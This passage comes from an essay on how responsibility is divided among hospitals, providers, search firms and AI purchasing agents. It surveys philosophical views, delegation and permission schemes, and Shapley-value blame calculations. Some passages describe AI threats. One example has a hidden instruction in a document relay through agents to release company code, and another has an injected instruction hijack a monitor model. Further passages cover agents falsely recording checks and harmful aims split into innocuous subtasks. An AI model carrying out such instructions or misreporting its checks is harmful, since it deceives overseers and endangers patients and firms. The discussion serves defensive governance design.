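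When Nyholm wrote in 2017, a car could not discuss the reasons for what it did, but a current purchasing agent can reply to criticism and revise an order. This may not make it a responsible agent, for the reasons Semler and others give, but the line between limited and responsible agency is less obvious than it was. People also supervise these systems less closely. Someone at the hospital may be able to switch the agent off but see none of its orders before it pays for them.

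Nyholm accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost all control of a machine, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. An abandoned search agent on a rented server is close to that robot because, although somebody set it up, nobody supervises it now. Nyholm's analysis therefore applies only while people keep their power over the agent, which is another reason a rule for sharing responsibility needs limits on what agents can do.

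### Four questions to ask in advance

A more recent proposal turns such questions into a checklist. *Behind the Paper*, a post accompanying the 2026 article *From Assistants to Agents*, argues that AI is neither a mere tool nor an independent actor. People, institutions and technical design enable and limit the initiative an agent appears to take. According to *From Fear to Framework*, another companion post, the article examines such arrangements along four dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the syringes.

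| Dimension | Question | In the syringe case |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Who sets a process in motion? | The buyer starts the purchase, and the agent contacts the search agents |
| Decision scope | What decisions do people hand over, and how serious are they? | The choice of seller for medical equipment, up to $20,000 |
| Oversight | Who can monitor, review, intervene or revise? | Nobody reviews the seller before the agent pays |
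| Responsibility attribution | Who answers when the outcome is harmful or disputed? | The parties have not agreed on this |

Initiative, decision scope and oversight describe how an arrangement works, but the parties have to decide responsibility attribution separately. *From Fear to Framework* acknowledges that its framework makes such questions more visible without answering them. It does offer a useful test for health care, which is whether oversight is in proportion to the clinical importance of what people hand over. A hospital that lets an agent choose medical equipment with no review fails this test even if no bad order has arrived yet. The test does not show whether the hospital or the provider should have supplied the missing review, so the parties need a rule such as Floridi's, or a contract, to settle that.

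### Whether the agent gets a share

People who hold the middle position disagree about whether the AI agent itself shares responsibility. Nyholm divides responsibility only among humans. Keles (2025), in *Distributed Virtue and the Phantom Agent*, calls an AI system a "phantom agent", which is neither a tool nor a moral agent, and treats responsibility as shared between people and AI systems. But Keles comes close to Nyholm's view by writing that such a system is morally "more akin to an instrument" and that accountability should lead back to the people in charge.

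One of Keles's examples shows why. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Someone had turned off the emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and the safety driver was not paying attention. Headlines nevertheless said that the self-driving car had killed her. Calling the car an agent is harmless only if people go on to ask who turned off the emergency braking.

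Floridi's position in 2016 was less clear. His network of responsible agents explicitly includes software, and he mentions the bots that made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014, but he leaves the question of responsibility for their mistakes to another article. Perhaps a bot is responsible only in the sense that it is one of the things to correct. This would fit his later view that AI agents cannot be held responsible, and his earlier comparison with a river that floods.

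Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, argues that some artificial agents could bear a real share of responsibility. Strasser distinguishes two kinds of criteria that we use to divide responsibility between people. One kind concerns what each person can do in the situation, such as predicting what will happen and stepping in. The other concerns established relationships, such as parent and child or teacher and pupil. Both kinds usually lead to the same division of responsibility. For example, a driving instructor is more responsible than a learner, both because she can handle situations that the learner cannot and because she is the teacher.

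Strasser then replaces the instructor with a driving assistance system, and the criteria no longer lead to the same conclusion. The system may process more information than the learner and react faster, so judged by its abilities, it should bear more of the responsibility. But in our established relationships we treat every machine as a tool, so we assign all of the responsibility to people. Strasser suggests that we may need to revise these relationships for machines that are more like partners than tools.

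Strasser assumes that moral agency comes in degrees and that some artificial agents have a minimal form of it. Speed and memory give a machine more influence over the outcome, but they are not evidence that it understands why the outcome matters. At most, the argument shows how large a machine's share of responsibility might be if it qualified for any.

Strasser also applies this view only where the person and the machine can both intervene, and excludes machines that people merely start. A purchasing agent that pays before the buyer can react seems to be excluded. So the agent could share responsibility when it works alongside the buyer, but not when it works alone, which is when a responsible person is hardest to find.

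Strasser raises two further problems. The first is Sparrow's point about punishing machines, which Strasser partly answers with liability insurance that would at least cover the damage. The second is that an agent seems to become a tool again once someone switches it off, whereas a person remains responsible after the job is finished.

On Strasser's account, the agent's share of responsibility reduces other people's, because people who cannot predict a machine deserve a smaller share. The patients could then lose part of their claim if the agent had no insurance. Under Floridi's default, each party is already responsible for the whole, so adding the agent does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

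Other writers give the agent duties without addressing blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the agent responsible for rejecting false results from its tools and protecting the user from harm, while the user has final responsibility for the decision to use the system. The paper uses "agent" to mean the software that coordinates the model and the tools, so these duties could also serve as a specification for the provider's engineers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to build agents that obey the law even when their principals tell them not to. Such agents would be "legal actors", which have duties, but not "legal persons". Such a purchasing agent would refuse to buy from an unlicensed seller even if the buyer told it to.

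### Whether this is only the tool view again

If people and organisations bear all the responsibility, the middle position is hard to distinguish from the tool view. Köhler (2020) raises this objection to Nyholm in *Instrumental Robots*. Köhler accepts that current AI systems are agents under supervision, but denies that people collaborate with them. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, two parties act together only if each intends that they do so, each intends this to happen through both parties' intentions and compatible plans, and both know all this. A self-driving car needs no such intention. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car has the goal of reaching an address.

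In Köhler's view, people use these systems as instruments, as they use horses and police dogs. A dog is an agent too, but it is no mystery who is responsible for what it does. Its trainer must train it properly and warn the buyer about its faults. Its handler must keep it away from bystanders and not use it for jobs that are too risky. Köhler thinks similar rules should apply to AI, and that they should be stricter because people have more control over how AI behaves than over how a dog does. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5% chance of hurting a bystander, it makes no moral difference which one someone uses. Even the bank robbery fits this account, since the adult uses the child as an instrument.

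Köhler is persuasive about collaboration. Nyholm asks who supervises a machine and who can stop it, but as Köhler notes, we would ask the same questions about any instrument. So on the question of who deserves blame, the version of the middle position that gives the agent no share restates the tool view. Strasser's version is different, but only because it must show, as the agent view must, that a machine can be responsible.

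The views still differ on harms that nobody could be blamed for. Suppose the hospital, the provider and both search firms all took reasonable care, and the syringes got through because of a combination that nobody expected. Köhler would call this an accident and hold no one responsible. Under Floridi's rule, all four would be responsible unless they could rebut the default, and they would have to explain the order and correct their systems. A supporter of the tool view could also accept this rule, since strict liability for defective products already works similarly. But the rule does not follow from the claim that agents are tools, so the supporter would have to argue for it separately.

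The comparison with dogs is also incomplete because agents can bring in other agents. A handler knows which dog is on the lead, but a hospital's purchasing agent can bring in search agents that nobody at the hospital has heard of. An agreement that covered only the hospital and the provider would leave out both of the firms whose listings led to the order.

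## How delegation, permissions and records can assign responsibility

To cover firms that the purchasing agent finds for itself, the terms of an agreement must be sent with the task, so that each firm accepts its part before its agent starts work. Several groups of researchers have designed ways to do this with permissions, contracts and signed records.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023 and written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the agent provider could have made the agent wait for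 approval, the user could have kept control of spending, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree beforehand on basic precautions for each party, so that investigators can ask who skipped a precaution that would have prevented the harm.

OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests seven practices. People should test an agent for the task, require approval for its most serious actions, and give it cautious default behaviour. They should keep a readable record of what it does, have a second AI system monitor it, and give it an identifier that can be traced to its user. Someone should always be able to shut it down, along with any agents it has started. Later designs reuse most of these ideas. The paper does not settle how to divide the work among the parties, and it deals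 mostly with a single agent that has a single user.

### How much to hand over

Someone first has to decide which actions to leave to an agent at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. They sort systems into five levels according to what the model determines:

1. The model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
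2. The model chooses between paths that developers have written.
3. The model chooses which tool to use and what to put into it.
4. The model determines which step comes next and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues then consider how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, are affected as the level rises. A mistake at the lowest level is only a wrong answer, but at higher levels it can lead the agent to choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Privacy and security also suffer, because an agent that does more needs access to more accounts. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders,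 but at the fifth, the agent may create a security vulnerability they didn't anticipate.

Some benefits also grow with autonomy, such as the time an accurate agent saves. But Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They acknowledge that others want fully autonomous systems in order to understand human intelligence or to help solve problems such as hunger, but argue that people should keep some control even over a system capable of this.

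The argument is based on a review of research, news and marketing material, not on a count of the harm done by agents at each level. This review gives good support to the claim that risks rise with autonomy, but weaker support to the claim that the benefits could never outweigh them. The top level is also hard to apply because the paper defines it inconsistently. The scale places any system that writes and runs code there, but elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment. The purchasing agent writes no code, so it belongs on the fourth level, yet it can spend $20,000 on dangerous syringes.

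*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using two scales. The autonomy scale runs from an agent that carries out single commands to one that works alone while a person watches. The agency scale measures what the agent can affect, from reasoning about supplied text, through reading outside sources and writing drafts, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The purchasing agent is at the top of both scales, where people have the least chance to correct the most serious errors. The hospital could reduce the agent's autonomy by requiring the buyer to approve each payment, or its agency by letting it prepare orders but not pay for them.

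Safin and Balta describe six tactics for making such adjustments in settings with strict rules, such as public administration. Three of them change how much people are involved. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, however good the agent's output looks. With escalation, the agent stops when its confidence is low or the case is outside its remit. Handing a subtask to a specialised agent takes a person out of the work, and Safin and Balta warn that it makes errors harder to attribute. The other three change what the agent can affect. Designers can add or remove tools, restrict what a tool accepts, or turn a final action into a draft that someone has to confirm. A restriction inside the tool is especially useful because it holds even when the model's output contains a forbidden request.

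In one case, an agent in a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, they dropped this checkpoint and sent only doubtful items to an expert. They counted the emails as reversible because a colleague who received the wrong document could correct the mistake. An email to an outsider could not be reversed once the recipient had read it.

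### Matching authority to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents the most complete design. In its framework, whoever delegates a task also hands over authority and responsibility, so both sides need to know the limits of each. The framework starts by describing the task along 11 dimensions. Three matter most for responsibility: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily someone could check the result.

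An agent that does routine, reversible work can hold standing permissions. For serious work, such as health care, it would receive access only when needed and for as long as the task lasts, in some cases after a person has approved. If a subtask fails and its effects are reversible, the software can reassign it to another agent, but if the subtask is critical and irreversible, the software must stop the work at once or call a human.

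Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to hand over a task only if someone can check the outcome. If nobody can, the delegating agent should divide the task further until each part can be checked. "Find a good syringe supplier" is hard to check, but "find a supplier whose licence number is in the official register" is easy. This rule has limits, because a valid licence does not prove that the syringes work. Checking that might take a laboratory test, which dividing up the purchase would not provide.

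Tests also do not remove the need for judgment along the way. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders people carry out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a slightly wrong instruction can pass through all of them unchallenged. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request, or ask a human about it, when it breaks no rule but is unclear in context.

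### Passing on fewer permissions

When an agent passes on part of a task, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. The search agents need to know what the hospital wants to buy, but they do not need its payment details. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a digital token that carries its own restrictions, such as permission to read one folder and change nothing. Each agent in the chain can add restrictions before passing the token on. Someone who takes over an agent at the end of the chain then gets only that agent's few permissions. The software can also cancel permissions along the whole chain when an agent behaves suspiciously.

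In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) work out how a computer system could enforce such limits. They distinguish six types of delegation, which the hospital might use as follows.

| Type of delegation | Limit | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The agent can do anything the buyer can do |
| Scoped | Only certain actions or resources | The agent can order supplies but not change contracts |
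| Conditional | Only while a condition holds | The agent can pay only sellers with a valid licence |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of further handovers | The search agents cannot pass the search on |
| Temporal | An expiry time | The permission ends on Friday evening |
| Group | Approval by several people | A buyer and a pharmacist must both agree |

Under their system, an agent can use a resource only if it passes two tests at the moment of the request. It must be working in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs, and an unbroken chain of valid delegations must lead to it from a human who has permission to use the resource herself:

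*agents with access = agents working in the right area ∩ agents with a valid chain from an authorised human*

Ibrahim and Li prove that, if the organisation sets up the system correctly, no agent can obtain access in any other way. When a delegation expires or someone withdraws it, every agent whose access depended on it loses that access.

In one example of how permissions can help, a software developer, Alice, delegates to a planning agent. The planning agent lets a second agent read documents and can let a third change code. One of the documents contains a hidden instruction to release the company's code. The instruction may mislead the reading agent, but that agent has no permission to act on the code, so the system refuses any attempt to release it. The protection is less complete if the coding agent already has its permission. The reading agent could repeat the instruction in its summary,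 the planning agent could pass it on, and the coding agent could then carry it out with a valid chain of delegation back to Alice.

A valid chain leads to the person whose authority the agents used, but it establishes little about blame. In the syringe case, it leads to the buyer, and investigators would also need a record of how the hospital and the provider came to give her the agent.

### Tying an agent to an owner

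A chain of permissions is of little use if nobody knows who owns the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity for agents with four parts: a digital fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent usually behaves, a secret key with which it signs its actions, and a delegation from a human owner. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent make trades of up to $50,000 between two dates. Before each trade, the software checks that Alice owns the agent, that she granted this permission and has not withdrawn it, and that the date falls within the agreed period. Because Alice signed the delegation, she cannot easily deny later that the agent was hers.

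The model's fingerprint gives limited certainty about which model is running. Developers keep their models secret, so outsiders cannot continuously compare the running model with the registered one and have to look for changes in behaviour instead. If an agent that is supposed to answer within 200 milliseconds takes 220, someone may have swapped the model, or the computer may just be busy. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a swap will go undetected if every measure stays within the permitted range.

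Identifying the owner can be difficult too. This system lets people create their own identifiers and relies on other services to connect them to real people. The owner of an abandoned search agent might have registered under an identifier that was never connected to a real person. The signatures would then prove that the same person had authorised everything the agent did, but this would be of little help to patients who could not find out who that person was. Shavit and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in 2023. Firms could refuse to make payments to agents, or share private data with them, unless the agents had an identifier that could be traced to an accountable user. That would make anonymous agents less useful in business.

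### Who answers to whom

Once the parties are known, they can agree on who pays for whose mistakes. Suppose the hospital (A) gives work to the agent provider (B), whose agent gives part of it to a search firm (C). In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, B has to check C's work and obtain signed proof of it. B then delivers the finished job and this proof to A. A checks B's own work and whether B properly examined C's. If C's failure costs A money, A can still claim from B under their contract, and B can try to recover the money from C.

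This arrangement solves one of the hospital's main problems, since the hospital can hold the provider to account without knowing about the search firm. It also gives the provider a reason to choose its search firms carefully. But the hospital depends on the provider's ability to check others, and if the provider is bankrupt, the hospital can't pursue its claim against firms further down the chain. In a chain of six or seven firms, the first firm can hardly judge whether all the others did their checks.

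Tomašev and colleagues therefore want "liability firebreaks" in long delegation chains. At a point fixed in the contract, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the other agents, or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. The framework describes agents as accepting liability, but an agent with no money of its own cannot compensate anyone. For the firebreak to protect the hospital, a firm or an insurer has to cover the liability the agent accepts.

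*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* nearly reverses this order. It applies Promise Theory, which treats models, tools, agents and people as independent parties that can make promises only about themselves. The search firm can promise to send listings, but it cannot promise that the purchasing agent will use them well. The "Downstream Principle" puts responsibility on the party that receives something and chooses to act on it, so an agent that follows a model's suggestion is responsible for doing so. Suppliers must still make an honest effort to keep the promises they advertise.

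Under both approaches, the provider cannot guarantee what a search firm will do. It can only promise to check the firm's results and to pay if the check fails, which is enough for a chain of contracts. The approaches differ on who bears the loss when nobody has promised anything. The Downstream Principle works reasonably well for a firm that sells raw listings to an agent able to look up a licence, but badly when the receiver cannot check. The patients, for example, are the last to receive the syringes, but it would be absurd to hold them responsible for accepting an injection.

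### The syringes under such a scheme

Suppose the hospital and the provider had built a scheme like this before the buyer typed her instruction. The purchase might then go as follows:

1. The hospital's head of purchasing registers as the agent's owner and signs its permissions. It may buy medical supplies for up to $20,000 in total until Friday.
2. The purchasing agent sends the two search agents a description of the syringes. They may search, but they receive no payment details and may not pass the task on.
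3. Each search agent returns the unlicensed seller, with a signed statement of what its firm has checked.
4. The purchasing agent drafts an order. The payment tool looks for the seller in the official register of licences and, if the seller is new, asks a pharmacist to approve the order.
5. The tool pays only if the seller is in the register and the pharmacist has agreed.

The order stops at the fourth step because the seller is not in the register. It would stop there even if the agent had falsely recorded a licence check, because the tool checks the register itself. Splitting the order into four would not get it through either, as long as the tool applies its checks to every order.

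The payment stops because somebody thought about licences beforehand and built a check into the tool. The other safeguards would not have been enough. The agent had permission to buy syringes at that price, and both search firms could truthfully have signed a statement that their listing matched the request. A pharmacist who saw only the words "supplier verified" might well have approved the order, and would then have been there mainly to take the blame. Without the licence check, the scheme would have kept a thorough record of the order but still let it through.

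The record becomes important if the syringes reach the wards anyway. Who answers would depend on which safeguard failed.

| What went wrong | What the record would show | Who would answer under the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital switched off the licence check to save time | The change, its date and the manager who signed it | The hospital |
| The provider promised a check that its tool did not make | A payment with no search of the register before it | The provider, to the hospital |
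| The provider relied on a search firm's false statement that the seller had a licence | The statement and the firm's signature | The provider, to the hospital; the search firm, to the provider |
| The seller got into the register with forged papers | A successful search of the register | The seller, or whoever accepted liability for the chain if the seller has disappeared |

These contracts bind only the firms. The patients have signed none of them, so what they can claim depends on the law. If the patients can get the record, it could still help them by showing which firms were involved and what each had promised.

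Timing is another difficulty with relying on the contracts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent's side should deposit money before it starts work and lose it if the work is bad. Under their scheme, the customer has a fixed period in which to object, and an error found later only lowers the agent's reputation score. A hospital can store syringes for months before it uses them, so it would need a much longer period than a firm that buys translations.

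### What it costs

The computer checks themselves can be fast. Ibrahim and Li tested their permission system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The Google Drive tests had up to about 1,000 users and nearly 800,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. A few slow checks raised the average to as much as 2.2 times what it had been without the added rules, but someone buying syringes would not notice the difference.

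Shavit and colleagues estimate that using a second copy of the same model to monitor everything the first one produces may double the computing bill. They also warn that a hidden instruction that takes over the first model could take over the monitor too. Human approval is slow, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that negotiation and checking can take more effort than a short, low-risk task is worth, so they would let such tasks bypass most of their scheme.

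That exception makes it tempting to call a task low-risk, since an agent that skips its checks will be cheaper and faster than its competitors. Tomašev and colleagues also fear that poorer users could be left to rely on unchecked agents, unable to afford safer ones. They propose compulsory checks for certain tasks, including making payments and handling health data, as well as a basic level of reliability for every user. The syringe order would fall under the rule on payments.

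Someone also has to price the liability that a firm accepts at a firebreak. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes using activity inside the model to measure how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it proceeds without help and how persistently it pursues a goal. Insurers could then charge more for agents that score highly and work in sensitive fields. The idea still needs testing, and an insurer might learn more from the agent's spending limit and past claims.

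In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues examined the main protocols, the shared rules by which agents and tools exchange messages, and found that much of the necessary software was also missing. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gave an agent either full use of a tool or none. Agent2Agent, which lets agents give each other tasks, had no standard place for proof that a task was complete. A third protocol, AP2, could carry a signed permission to spend up to a set amount, but it could not hold the money back until someone had checked the work.

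### What a record leaves out

A good record is strong evidence of who did what and who could have stopped it, so it bears directly on causation and control. It is weaker evidence of what people knew. The pharmacist's signature proves that she approved the order, but not that she understood it. The record may also contain nothing about the engineer who never thought of a licence check. To judge whether she should have, investigators would have to look outside the record, for example at what similar providers do or at earlier complaints.

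Signatures similarly prove only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, so a statement with a valid signature can still be false. The agent's account of its reasons can also be false. Shavit and colleagues note that models do not always rely even on the reasoning they write down as they work. The hospital could therefore reconstruct every step of the purchase and still not know why the agent preferred this seller.

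A single firm's records may also show only part of what happened. Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone with a harmful aim can divide it into harmless-looking subtasks, so that no single agent sees their purpose. The same can happen by accident when agents from four firms each place part of one large order. The firms could discover this by combining their records, but the records may contain trade secrets or patients' data. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof partly solves this problem by letting a firm prove a particular fact about its data, such as that an order stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else. But somebody has to know which fact to ask about, and four proofs that each order was below the limit would not reveal that the total was above it.

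## Whether responsibility can be fully divided among the contributors

Contracts can settle in advance which firm pays for a failure, and good records can help investigators find the safeguard that failed. But when several parties fail at once, someone still has to decide each one's share of the responsibility. Floridi's default makes everyone fully responsible, so no one has to decide shares. Other writers have tried to calculate them, and one recent paper offers a proof that some groups of people and AI agents cannot divide responsibility acceptably.

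### Three rules for one order

A simplified version of the syringe case has only three contributions. The purchasing agent missed the licence check, and two search firms each listed the unlicensed seller. The harm could occur only if the agent missed the check and at least one of the firms listed the seller. Whoever answers for the agent, such as its provider or the hospital, also answers for the missed check.

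Under Floridi's default, each of the three parties has a responsibility of 1, rather than a share of a total. The patients can therefore demand a full explanation, and perhaps full compensation, from any of them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a "degree of responsibility", which measures how close a contribution came to being decisive. They count the smallest number of other things, N, that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this contribution. If the contribution was a cause at all, then:

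*degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)*

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

In the syringe case, the order would have failed if the agent had looked up the licence, so the missed check was decisive, N is 0 and the degree is 1. Removing only the first listing would have changed nothing, because the second would have led to the same order. The first listing would have been decisive if the second firm had not listed the seller, so its N is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for the second listing. A degree of 1/2 means that the listing was one change away from being decisive. It cannot mean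 half of the responsibility, because the three degrees add up to 2.

The Shapley value, by contrast, divides a fixed total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes it as the average of a party's marginal contributions, meaning the difference the party makes when it joins the others. Calculating it here involves taking the six possible orders in which the three contributions could arrive one at a time and noting which contribution completes the conditions for the harm in each order.

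| Order of arrival | Contribution that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Missed check, listing 1, listing 2 | Listing 1 |
| Missed check, listing 2, listing 1 | Listing 2 |
| Listing 1, missed check, listing 2 | Missed check |
| Listing 2, missed check, listing 1 | Missed check |
| Listing 1, listing 2, missed check | Missed check |
| Listing 2, listing 1, missed check | Missed check |

The missed check completes the harm in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each of the two listings completes it in one order, so its share is 1/6. The three shares add up to 1.

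*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a reason to prefer the Shapley value for dividing a group's blame, based on three requirements. The members' shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the members must not change anyone's share. If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, the member's share must be at least as large in the first situation. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets requirements of this kind. Anyone who objects to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 therefore has to reject one of the requirements or dispute the blame figures for the groups.

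### Adding more parties

To test the three rules, suppose ten search firms had listed the seller instead of two. Under Floridi's default, every figure stays at 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree stays at 1 for the missed check but falls to 1/10 for each listing. The Shapley value is 10/11 for the missed check and 1/110 for each listing.

Yet each firm was just as careless as before, and its listing would still have been enough to lead to the order. A search firm could reduce its figure by working in an industry where everyone is careless. This makes some sense if the figure measures influence on the outcome, but very little if it measures blame. The same problem arises with the two assassins who shot the mayor. The Shapley value gives each assassin 1/2, whether either bullet was enough to kill her or both were needed, but a murderer doesn't become half as guilty because someone else fired at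 the same moment.

The Shapley value also depends on which contributions investigators count. Suppose they add the buyer's instruction as a fourth contribution, since the agent would have ordered nothing without it. The instruction and the missed check then get 5/12 each, and each listing gets 1/12. The missed check's share drops from about 67% to 42%, although nothing about the check has changed. A firm that wanted a smaller share would therefore have a reason to name more contributors. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not change when investigators add the buyer.

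The order of the numbers may matter more than their exact values. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that a responsibility figure may have no meaning by itself but can still rank causes by importance. Both calculations rank the missed check above the listings. This seems right, because correcting the check would have prevented the harm, while correcting one listing would not. All such calculations also depend on investigators knowing which steps mattered, which can be hard to establish from an agent's logs.

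People's judgments follow a similar ranking, but not the same proportions. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 83 students in Jerusalem to assign blame within an imaginary team of four. Two members were indispensable, but the team needed only one of the other two to succeed. In one version, only one of the indispensable members succeeded. The students rated the other indispensable member's blame at 6.09 on a seven-point scale, and the interchangeable pair's at 5.43 and 5.44.

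The Shapley shares for this version of the game are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as with the syringes, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three. The students assigned the most blame to the member with the largest Shapley share, but far less than four times as much as they assigned to each of the others. They rated each person separately, so their ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

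The experiments also support the idea behind Chockler and Halpern's measure. In a second experiment, with 61 students in London, blame for one of the interchangeable members rose from 5.75 to 6.95 on a 0-to-10 scale when both indispensable members succeeded and her own success would have saved the team.

### What each party could expect

The figures for the syringes don't reflect what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge by defining blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible, or should have considered possible, weighted by how likely each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and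 the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A search firm's blame can be worked out in the same way. Suppose it should have known that one purchasing agent in ten skips the licence check, and that half the time another service lists the same seller. If the agent makes the check, the listing does no harm. If the agent skips it, the firm's degree of responsibility is 1 when its listing is the only one and 1/2 when there is another. Its degree of blame is then:

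*0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075*

The figure is low because the harm was unlikely when the firm listed the seller. Chockler and Halpern do not offer it as a measure of moral blame. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter morally.

Friedenberg and Halpern start from an account in which a person's blameworthiness depends on how much she could have lowered the probability of the harm, and is reduced if doing so would have been very burdensome. This account works badly for groups. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman rightly expects at least ten others to overfish, so he can hardly change the outcome and his blameworthiness is close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame.

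To correct this, Friedenberg and Halpern ask what each subgroup could have achieved by coordinating and how hard coordinating would have been, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on a system of fines are very much to blame, but there is little blame to divide if no two of them speak the same language. Two search firms that have never heard of each other are more like the fishermen without a common language, while firms in the same trade association could have agreed to screen their sellers.

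On this account, the total blameworthiness to divide can be well below 1. In another of their examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted. Given what one member believed, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39 and her own is about 0.07. If changing her vote had been less burdensome, her figure would rise to 0.12, because she would have had less excuse.

### Dividing a bill

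Shares that add up to exactly 1 make most sense for money. The patients have lost a certain amount, and if the hospital pays all of it, it needs to know how much to claim back from the others. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for such claims. In one of their cases, two campers each fail to put out a campfire, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Both campers would be excused under the everyday test for a cause, but under the Shapley value they each owe half.

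A court may also want whoever behaved worse to pay more. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law on civil wrongs, proposes dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), by the same two authors, matches this procedure to a version of the Shapley value that weights the parties differently. In the syringe example, a court could use the weights to make a search firm that had advertised vetted suppliers pay more than one that had promised only raw listings.

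The objection about careless industries is much weaker here. If ten firms listed the seller, each may reasonably pay less than if only two had, since the patients' losses are no larger, but none of the ten is less careless as a result.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more pessimistic argument comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, who offer a proof that responsibility cannot be fully divided once AI agents become autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and they set four conditions, or axioms, for any acceptable division among individuals:

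1. Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action made a difference to the probability of the outcome.
2. Foreseeability Bound: a party's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what the party did and knew at the time.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one party must have a share above some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and at least one AI agent. In a loop, each member's output influences the next member, and the last influences the first. The buyer and the purchasing agent form a loop of two if each reinforces the other's habit of ignoring supplier details. If people review an agent's output but the agent never adapts to their response, there is no loop, and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is.

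Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model in a hospital scores 0.30 and 0.85, so its autonomy is 0.255. The autonomy of a loop, *a*, is the lowest autonomy among its AI agents.

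Before the main proof, they argue for a preliminary result, or lemma. Every member of a loop has to predict at least one agent whose private reasoning the member cannot see. They conclude that no member can give the outcome a probability higher than 1 − *a*. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect. By Attributability, nobody outside the loop can have a share.
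2. By the lemma and the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is at most 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
3. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. This is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1, which happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

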